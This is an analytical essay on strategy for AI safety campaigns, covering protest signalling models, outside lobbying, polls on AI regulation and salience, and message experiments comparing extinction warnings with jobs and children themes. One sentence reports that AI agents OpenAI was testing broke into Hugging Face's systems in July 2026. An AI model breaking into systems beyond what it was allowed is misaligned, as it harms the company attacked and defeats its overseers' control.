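The same reversal occurs in their own model. When informative citizens are few compared with the noise, a lawmaker rarely responds to turnout, so citizens have little reason to take part. A few more informative citizens make her more responsive, which gives others a reason to join. This feedback makes small movements fragile, because if taking part becomes even slightly harder, everyone except the committed activists can drop out. When informative citizens are plentiful, the lawmaker will probably make the right decision whether or not any one of them takes part, so people free-ride. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows that when there is little noise to begin with, a bit more of it brings out more informative citizens, because the outcome is less certain and each of them is more likely to affect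 it.

Organisations face the problem as well. In *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, Battaglini and Roland Bénabou described two patterns among interest groups. In one, every group lobbies even when it has little cause to, and the policymaker responds only if all of them lobby. In the other, groups lobby only when they have a good case, so the policymaker responds even when fewer of them do. An AI safety organisation that describes every bill as humanity's last chance makes policymakers less likely to listen when other groups have something urgent to say.

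### When leaders take an issue to the public

Outside lobbying means influencing lawmakers by mobilising their constituents rather than by meeting the lawmakers in private. Ken Kollman, a political scientist who interviewed representatives of interest groups in Washington, argued in *Outside Lobbying* (1998) that it has two purposes. A group can signal to lawmakers that voters already care about an issue, and it can make more voters care. Signalling works because it is easier to get letters from concerned people than from indifferent ones, so lawmakers can infer something about public opinion from the size of the response. The inference is weaker when a group is rich, because it can pay for a large campaign about something few people would otherwise have noticed.

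In *Who Leads Whom?* (2006), Brandice Canes-Wrone studied when presidents appeal to the public for support. These appeals mainly raise the salience of an issue and do much less to change people's positions. Presidents should therefore publicise proposals that are already popular but that Congress would not otherwise pass. Publicity for an unpopular proposal only alerts voters to something they dislike, and if a popular proposal is already prominent, Congress has reason to act without an appeal. Canes-Wrone found that the domestic proposals presidents took to the public were indeed mostly popular.

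On this theory, a policy that people support without much thought is the best candidate for an appeal, which is encouraging for AI safety campaigns if their polls are right. But politicians who choose issues this way will follow public opinion on AI rather than lead it. Campaigners who want something drastic, such as a permanent ban on superintelligence, may need to make it popular before any president will support it.

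Calling a march is also a gamble. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that her voters care about AI risk. If they do, a march in her city has a 60% chance of being large, and if they don't, a 10% chance. A large march raises her estimate that they care from 50% to 86%, but a small one lowers it to 31%. A campaign with real but untested support might do better to keep meeting her in private until it can draw a large crowd.

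The clarity of a protest's message matters as well as the protest's size. *Loud and Clear* (2017), which examined the effect of protest on congressional attention, argued that protests with a focused message are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. This is a problem for walkouts that combine concerns about careers, nearby data centres, privacy and human survival. Combining these concerns brings in more people, but a lawmaker who wants to satisfy them could restrict data centres and leave the most dangerous models unregulated.

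### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to try to build a mass movement. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay that circulated among them, leans towards persuading policymakers and experts, but accepts that people who are better at reaching the public could do that instead.

The first risk it raises is polarisation. If voters split into camps for and against safety, perhaps along party lines, campaigners lose the cooperation of one party, and the other will shape AI policy to fit the rest of its ideology. The models above also suggest that when warning about AI becomes a party position, the party's politicians will warn whether or not the danger is real. Voters would then learn as little from these warnings as from the habitual critic's, and would learn more only from a politician who broke with the party line.

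One reply to this is that politicians and online commentators will polarise the issue whatever campaigners do. The essay concedes that the issue had already become political without much effort from campaigners, and by 2026 the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, was calling AI policy "already partisan" in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. A mass campaign might still make the polarisation worse. The other reply is that campaigners could address the public in neutral terms. The essay is sceptical, because a movement attracts people with other causes and finds it hard to keep them off the platform.

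Mass campaigns may also distort the message. Misconceptions spread easily in popular debate, and according to the essay, honesty is likely to be harder when addressing millions than when briefing a few. But messages get distorted in private too. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, his team found only one that used the word "takeover". So although mass campaigns may exaggerate the danger, officials who receive only polite briefings may never hear of it.

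The essay also argues that lobbying a few hundred officials is quicker than changing the minds of millions, which matters a great deal if dangerous systems are only a few years away. It adds that most people care about a risk only once it affects their daily lives, which could be too late with AI. It accepts climate change as a counterexample, since activists built a popular movement around harm that lay mainly in the future.

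The essay's strongest evidence for working quietly is that officials manage some risks, such as asteroids and biological weapons, without public demand. It also cites parties' cooperation on corn subsidies and copyright extensions while voters pay no attention. These examples are weaker than they look, because farmers and film studios have large direct stakes in subsidies and copyright and lobby for them, while no powerful industry loses money when a government tracks asteroids. In frontier AI, the concentrated interests mostly oppose regulation, and they have better access to officials than civil society does. By one count that the head of CeSIA cites, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

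Supporters of a movement often cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits for only the largest and most expensive AI models. AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters argue that if even a moderate bill fails, private persuasion has reached its limit and politicians need a reason to fear voters. But one veto is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower AI transparency law, the following year.

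The best argument for involving the public may be that it could help policies last. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the policies that officials achieved without voters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and few voters noticed. Laws are harder to undo than orders, but governments can decline to enforce them. The head of CeSIA fears this will happen to the European Union's AI Act, and thinks it has already happened to the Union's law on social media platforms. Public attention would make it politically riskier for governments to neglect a law. But it could also lead to a law being repealed sooner, if voters came to see it as one party's achievement and the other party promised to repeal it.

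The think-tank head's own priority is the hundred to a thousand or so people who set, enforce and describe AI policy. He wants to move them from knowing that serious people worry about AI to pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. He counts 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and roughly three who would make that sacrifice. He runs an organisation that does this work and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He thinks public pressure is also important, but mostly a separate process.

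Private briefings may make it easier for a protest to change a lawmaker's mind. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, a protest can be informative only if the policymaker's burden of proof, the least evidence that would change her decision, is low enough. Briefings can lower this burden. A lawmaker who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and would act at 50%, needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hardly any march could provide that. If a few good briefings raise her estimate to 30%, she needs a ratio of only about 2.3. Briefings would have much less effect on a lawmaker who already believes in the danger but expects to lose donors by saying so, because she needs to know that enough of her voters would take her side.

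## What surveys show: wide support, low priority

Lawmakers can already see from polls whether their voters care about AI. Majorities support regulation in almost every survey, but hardly anyone mentions AI when asked to name the country's most important problem.

### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026. Asked about government regulation of AI, 65% said there had been "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Most Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little", and even among the few who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% did.

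Support was even higher in Britain, though the survey questions were different. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, polled 1,928 adults in late 2025. It found that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful AI tools (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*).

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants more people to press for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one (*On the Razor's Edge*, 2025). Earlier that year Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, including people in ten European countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) combines their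 answers with those of Americans. More people were concerned than excited about AI, and more trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate it than trusted the United States or China.

It's less clear what kind of regulation people have in mind. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) covers 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. They did not want companies to develop AI without government restrictions, but they thought only high-risk systems needed regulating. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that more than 70% of Americans in Anthropic's own 2026 survey supported government regulation, with privacy, child safety and corporate liability as their priorities. A government could satisfy people on all three and still let companies build superintelligence. Campaigners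 can fairly cite these polls in support of safety tests, but the polls are much weaker evidence of support for a ban.

### Safety against speed, and against China

In a poll of 2,702 registered American voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. Opponents of such rules often argue that the rules would let China overtake the United States. The polling firm Change Research ran the survey between 3 and 7 April 2026, and Swartz (2026) reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when the choice was between stricter rules at home and the competitiveness of American companies.

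Most of the voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. A forced choice shows which of two goals people rank higher, but they can still want both, and a politician can appeal to either one. Opponents of regulation can also appeal to people who worry about losing the AI race. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) found that about 60% of 1,509 Americans were at least somewhat concerned about other nations winning, while 30% were not concerned at all and 11% were unfamiliar with the topic.

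### How wording moves the result

Two statements in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll show how much people's answers depend on the wording. 89% agreed that companies should hold AI products back "until they are proved to be safe", even if "this slows things down", while 38% agreed that keeping pace with other countries on AI matters, even at the cost of "lighter rules".

A pollster could report that at most 11% of the British public would put speed before safety, or that 38% would, depending on whether the poll used only the first statement or only the second. If everyone responded to both statements, at least 27% agreed with both, since 89 and 38 add up to 127.

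Some of those people may have been consistent, because a country could relax many of its rules and still test products before release. Others probably showed acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. People do this to be polite, to finish sooner, or because each statement sounds reasonable on its own.

A rough calculation suggests that acquiescence isn't the main reason why more people favour caution. Suppose that the two statements are exact opposites, that nobody is neutral, and that a fixed share of people agree with everything while the rest answer sincerely. Each sincere person then agrees with one statement and each acquiescent person with two. The two results add up to 127%, so the acquiescent share is 27%. Subtracting that 27% from each result leaves 62% of the sample who sincerely prefer caution and 11% who sincerely prefer lighter rules,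 or 85% and 15% of sincere respondents. The calculation is only a guide, because the real statements are not exact opposites.

Change Research's forced choice avoids the problem because voters have to pick a side and can't simply agree. Rating scales introduce a different distortion when mild worries are counted together with strong ones. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,519 people were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in what AI systems produce, but only 58% were "very" or "extremely" concerned. By the same stricter count, the share concerned about foreign nations winning the AI race falls from 60% to 33%.

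Weakly held opinions are harder to detect. People who have never thought about AI policy will usually still answer a survey question, but their answer may change by next month, or after a politician they trust takes a side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than in any other area. On immigration, only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans gave that answer. The centre thinks many Americans do not yet see AI as an issue that divides the parties. Some respondents may also not have known what either politician would do.

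### Belief in catastrophe

Campaigners against frontier AI risk need people to believe in a particular danger, and general unease about AI doesn't show that people have that belief. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. It also cites research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophe unlikely. These findings are compatible, since a person can worry about a disaster they think has a 5% chance.

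When people explain in their own words why they distrust AI, they mostly mention more familiar problems. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August, two thirds of respondents did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. "Malicious use" could mean either a bioweapon or a fake phone call from a grandchild. Of the 16 concerns in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

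Travis M. also found that only 2.4% of participants were more worried about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Workers seem to think about jobs in a similar way. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but those in work did not think their own would disappear. The Annenberg survey, about a year later, offers some evidence that workers also worry for themselves, as 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Even so, much of the concern in these polls is about what will happen to other people.

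### How high AI ranks

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, so respondents mention AI only if they think of it themselves. Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,200 adults by telephone between 1 and 19 July. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the economy in general and the cost of living with 11% each. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5%, equivalent to fewer than six of the 1,200 respondents.

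That category may miss a few worries about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot might answer "unemployment", but there can't have been many such people, since unemployment got only 1%. The environment, including climate change, also got 1%, although climate campaigners have organised mass marches for years. A movement can therefore grow around an issue that few people name first. But Gallup's figures give a lawmaker little reason to think that AI will decide her election.

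More people choose AI as a concern when a survey includes it in a list of issues. In a poll of American voters that Gizmodo covered in April 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other. Two months later, GZERO Media (2026) described a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration.

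Much of the difference between just over a third and less than 0.5% probably comes from the questions, though Public First also covered many more countries. People can have several top concerns, and they may worry about what AI will do in five years while thinking rent is the bigger problem today. When people in Britain could choose more than one important issue in August 2025, 87% chose the cost of living and 82% the health service, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (2025).

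| What respondents had to do | Who answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, without a list | US adults, July 2026 (Gallup) | under 0.5% for computers and technology |
| Judge the importance of 39 issues | US voters, April 2026 (Gizmodo) | 29th |
| Rank their top concerns for the next five years | People in 15 countries, June 2026 (GZERO Media) | just over a third |
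| Rate their concern about AI misinformation | Americans, May 2026 (Verasight) | 86% at least somewhat concerned |

The figures are higher when the question does more to prompt people to think about AI. The first two rows matter most for a campaign that hopes to change how people vote, because voters choosing between candidates weigh AI against every other issue.

The Seismic Foundation found the same pattern in its five-country survey as a whole. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when asked about AI's effects on other parts of life, 60% were concerned that it would replace or disrupt human relationships, and 57% were concerned about jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for Seismic, conclude that people see AI as part of a wider set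 of changes that make life less stable. If so, campaigners could make AI a higher priority for the public by connecting it to concerns people already have. But people who became concerned in this way might not want anything done about the most capable systems.

### Did AI become a higher priority in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, too early for the news to have had much effect. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named computers and technology in both August and September, up from less than 0.5% in May, June and July, but the category had also reached 1% in April.

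In a sample of 1,200 people, 1% is 12 people, so chance could easily explain the change in either month. Two such months in a row are only weak evidence of a rise. Even if the rise was real, about 99 people in 100 still named something else. Gallup's category also does not separate people who feared rogue AI agents from people who disliked their children's phones.

By the midterm elections on 3 November, AI had become a campaign issue through data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their systems. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one built in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship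 of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns.

Voters can call many issues a "major factor", so that measure can overstate how high a priority an issue is. When voters had to pick one top issue from a list, the economy ranked first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

In the network's polling earlier in the year, people who did not want a data centre nearby were worried about the environment and local resources, so opposition to one does not show that a voter fears losing control of AI. The Annenberg survey found a related concern about household utility bills, which only 14% expected AI to affect positively. A politician can satisfy these voters by moving the data centre or making its owner pay for the electricity.

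Some voters may have opposed data centres because they object to AI in general. Most voters in the exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose data centres in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. But the poll doesn't show whether a voter was worried about electricity bills or extinction.

Internet searches, which people make without a pollster asking, also point towards everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2023, despite a widely reported statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspaper reports of child suicides connected with chatbots prompted more people to search for it.

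### Who pays for the poll

Many polls on AI come from organisations that want a particular answer. They rarely need to invent anything, because they can choose the questions, the wording and which results to publish. For example, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power, a campaign group, announced three weeks after the midterms that a Hart Research exit poll had given Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters.

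The CBS exit poll also indicates that the issue favoured Democrats, since most people who opposed data centres voted for them. But some of these opponents would have voted Democratic anyway, and although most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A party can therefore lead by 21 points on an issue and gain a much smaller share of votes from it.

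A survey result that goes against its sponsor's interests deserves more trust than one that helps the sponsor. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, found with the polling firm Ipsos that 39% of British adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and only 20% as an opportunity. Anthropic's own survey found that 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts. Neither sponsor had an obvious reason to exaggerate these doubts, though the institute could use them to argue for building public trust, and Anthropic could use them to support the kinds of regulation it favours.

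Seismic has the opposite interest. In its press release, it describes parts of the public as "tinder-dry" and predicts that one scandal could set off a surge of activism. The survey data behind this claim are much less dramatic.

### From answers to action

Seismic's researchers wanted to find the people most likely to act. They asked every respondent fifteen questions, each answered on a sliding scale between two opposed statements, and reduced the answers to a smaller number of underlying dimensions. A clustering algorithm then sorted respondents with similar views into twenty groups, averaging about 500 people each. The researchers picked five groups that were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more inclined to take civic action.

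One of Seismic's five groups, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would number 20.2 million people across the five countries. They are highly educated, use AI often, worry about its risks, and join protests much more than the average citizen. This could help an organiser decide whom to approach first. But Seismic chose the groups partly for their interest in civic action, so it was almost certain to find them inclined to act. Their past protests may have been about housing or Gaza, so they don't show that these people would protest about AI.

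Surveys also can't show whether a campaign has changed anyone's mind. In 2024, 72% of respondents to an Ada Lovelace Institute survey said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, compared with 62% in 2022–23. Between the two surveys, millions of people tried chatbots, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. Any of these, or something else, could have contributed to the ten-point rise, and without a control group nobody can tell how much the letter added.

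Even a strong personal worry about AI may not lead people to act politically. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

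## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Surveys measure what people already think about AI, but campaigners also need to know what to tell them. Some campaigners start with human extinction because it is the danger they most want governments to prevent. Others expect most people to dismiss that warning and would rather start with jobs, children or water supplies.

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from damage AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

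### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the critics' objection on 10,800 different people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants read about existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits, with one topic per group. Each participant in these groups read five headlines with a few opening lines, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

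Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each effect, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
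| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

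A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those predictions would still look right by chance at the 0.05 threshold, so the table gives p values adjusted for the number of tests.

The clearest effect is on the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, which rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale. This is as if about one reader in four had moved up by a point and the rest had not changed. The change is modest, but readers saw only five headlines.

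If the headlines about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. Only one of the seven changes in those ratings was negative, a drop of 0.42 in May, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the same rating rose slightly. Based on the unadjusted p value of 0.45, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

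This is good evidence that one person can worry about both kinds of harm. It is weaker evidence that newspapers and parliaments can attend to both, because they have limited space and time. An article about extinction could displace one about biased hiring software even if every reader cared about both. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

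Participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising, because anyone who took extinction literally should have rated its impact far above that of job losses or misinformation. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to show the difference, but people may also have trouble feeling how much worse extinction would be. If so, many readers of a warning about extinction may not grasp the size of the harm, which is the main advantage of such a warning.

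The experiments provide little evidence about mobilisation. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and AI policy, but they mainly analysed beliefs about harm.

### Choosing between eighteen messages

To find out what would make people act, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

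Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. If a participant picks A as the most compelling of four messages and D as the least, those two choices are enough to rank every pair except B and C. With 1,063 people answering 15 questions each, every message appeared about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (picks as most compelling − picks as least compelling) ÷ number of appearances

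Scores range from −1, for a message that lost every time, to +1, for one that won every time. A message that won as often as it lost scores zero. Like a forced choice between two statements, MaxDiff prevents acquiescence because respondents cannot agree with every message.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Participants more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranking last.

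However, MaxDiff can't show that any of the messages works. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 12 would sign after a message about jobs, 11 after one about children and 10 after one about extinction. Extinction would probably come last in a MaxDiff test of these three, although it doubles the number of signatures. If none of the messages had any effect on signing, participants would still have to pick a winner and a loser in every question, so the test would still produce a ranking. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to count signatures and include a control group that reads no message.

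Participants also had to judge their own reactions. They may have picked messages they agreed with, or ones they thought would persuade other people. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign petitions or contact their representatives, but participants' choices of the "most compelling" messages are at best a rough guide to which ones would do so.

Averages can also hide a committed minority. If a message about extinction appears 1,000 times, winning 200 times and losing 500, its score is −0.3. A blander message that wins 50 times and loses 50 scores zero, so it ranks higher. A politician who wants to offend nobody should choose the bland message, but an organiser looking for a few hundred volunteers might do better with the extinction message.

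Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but better-written messages might have improved the result for extinction too.

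The ranking also varied with age and politics. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such weapons are among the main dangers of frontier AI, so the test gives campaigners much more reason to doubt slogans about extinction than to stop talking about catastrophe.

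All four authors work for organisations with a stake in the subject: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Seismic's strategy is to reach the public through everyday concerns, which the ranking supports. But the authors also believe that AI poses an existential risk and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail with everyone else.

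### A randomised trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab, which had proposed message tests to donors, published results in 2026 from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Its own account, in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, describes 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, algorithmic bias and extinction. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction again came last.

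On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set its top argument to 100 and scaled the others to match, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Small differences in rank may be due to chance, since each group had only about 315 people if the groups were equal, but the gap between the top and the bottom is more likely to be real.

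The two rankings seem to disagree about jobs, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so their ranking cannot show how jobs would compare with one. The tests also took place in different countries and set different tasks. In one, participants compared four short messages, while in the other they read an argument and then considered what to do. Because the methods differ this much, extinction's last place in both rankings is more convincing than either result alone.

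There is some separate evidence that environmental messages change opinions. In an online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. The effects were similar whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety. That finding is less secure than the ranking, because the experiment randomised which argument people read but not how angry they became. People who anger easily may be more willing to act regardless of what they read. Still, people need someone to blame in order to be angry, and it is easier to blame a company that wants a town's water than an AI system that hasn't been built yet.

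The lab's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Seismic's. Its proposal on Manifund lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. According to ZNetwork, that fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article that describes the trial also asks other donors to support data centre campaigns. It therefore suited both the lab and the fund that the message about environmental harm did best. The result may still be right, but an independent replication would be useful.

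### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of extinction messaging to three features of human psychology. They did not measure any of these features in the message test, so their explanations rest on older research and on how well they fit the results.

Responses to messages about AI risk don't seem to fit terror management theory, which holds that people avoid thinking about their own death and that a reminder of it makes them defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. This can lead them to dismiss whatever reminded them, so they would notice a slogan such as "everyone dies" and then dismiss it. But readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more inclined to believe in a catastrophe after reading about one. Themes that did better than extinction also involved death. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus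 groups, people discussing children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves and whose families blamed chatbots. Weapons of mass destruction also outranked extinction. People may avoid only thoughts of their own death, but then a weapon that could kill them should put them off as well.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. After two years it has grown sixteenfold, but someone who extends the first six months' gain in a straight line expects it to grow only fivefold. That person would find a scenario of rapidly improving AI far-fetched, which could well explain why people see no urgency. The bias explains less about reactions to a one-sentence warning, which doesn't require readers to project growth. Researchers could test the idea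 by teaching some participants about doubling before they read the warning.

The remaining explanation is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This fits the success of the messages about jobs and children, but only if people can relate to an issue without having a direct stake in it. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to both themes, although many of these parents must have already retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. They may have been thinking of their families, or of strangers whose situation they could picture.

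If picturing the harm is what matters, campaigners could still warn about catastrophe but describe it differently. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study that compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was a hypothetical story about an identifiable future victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, while the others came from news reports. So a hypothetical disaster can be more compelling than real events, at least when it happens to a particular person. But this story involved a chemical weapon, and it would be harder to write a story about losing control of an AI system with a victim and a cause that readers recognise.

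Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case, the television film *The Day After* (1983), which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion although no viewer had experienced one. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it also means that familiarity can come from images and similar disasters, both of which a campaign can present to the public.

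A simpler explanation is that most people don't think AI will kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, and even an unbiased person who thinks job losses are probable and extinction is very improbable has good reason to find a message about job losses more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues think logic and expert opinion support the danger well, so they look for what stops the public from seeing it, while a sceptic would say that the public has judged the danger correctly.

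The best approach for campaigners depends on which explanation is correct. If people can't bear to think about extinction, more evidence won't help, but changing the subject might. If they don't believe the risk is real, better evidence or a warning from someone they have reason to trust could still persuade them.

### Would worry about jobs lead to rules for frontier AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people over jobs and children because they expect this to raise AI's salience and create demand for measures that also reduce the largest risks. Leicht opposes the general strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He describes two steps, in which campaigners first make AI safety widely salient and then channel the concern into an organised constituency that pressures policymakers. The message tests provide evidence about the first step, but they don't show what the concern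 leads to.

Fear of losing a job to AI could easily lead people to ask for retraining, stronger unions or a tax on automation instead of safety regulation. Opposition to data centres may not lead to safety regulation either. ZNetwork's article presents this opposition as an opportunity, because every data centre needs permits from officials who can refuse them, but a company refused in one county can train the same model in another.

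A reader who commented on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers and is in no sense an extension of job displacement.

Some rules can address both everyday harms and catastrophic risks from AI. If a law makes companies test chatbots for harm to children before release, it also creates inspectors, reporting duties and the power to block a release. A later government could use these to require tests for whether chatbots help with bioweapons. Liability works in a similar way, since a court that can hold a company responsible for one death can hold it responsible for many. A campaign about everyday harms would do more to reduce catastrophic risk if it asked for such rules than if it asked for compensation or for a data centre to be built elsewhere.

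How much carry-over the strategy needs depends on how much better the everyday message recruits. Suppose a message about jobs gets 100 people to write to their representatives and a message about extinction gets only 20. If 16 of those 20 ask for rules on frontier AI, the jobs message must lead at least 16 of its 100 writers to ask for the same thing. At 30 in 100 it would be nearly twice as good. At 5 in 100 it would be much worse, although the campaign could still report five times as many letters. (These numbers are invented, because none of the experiments measured the share.)

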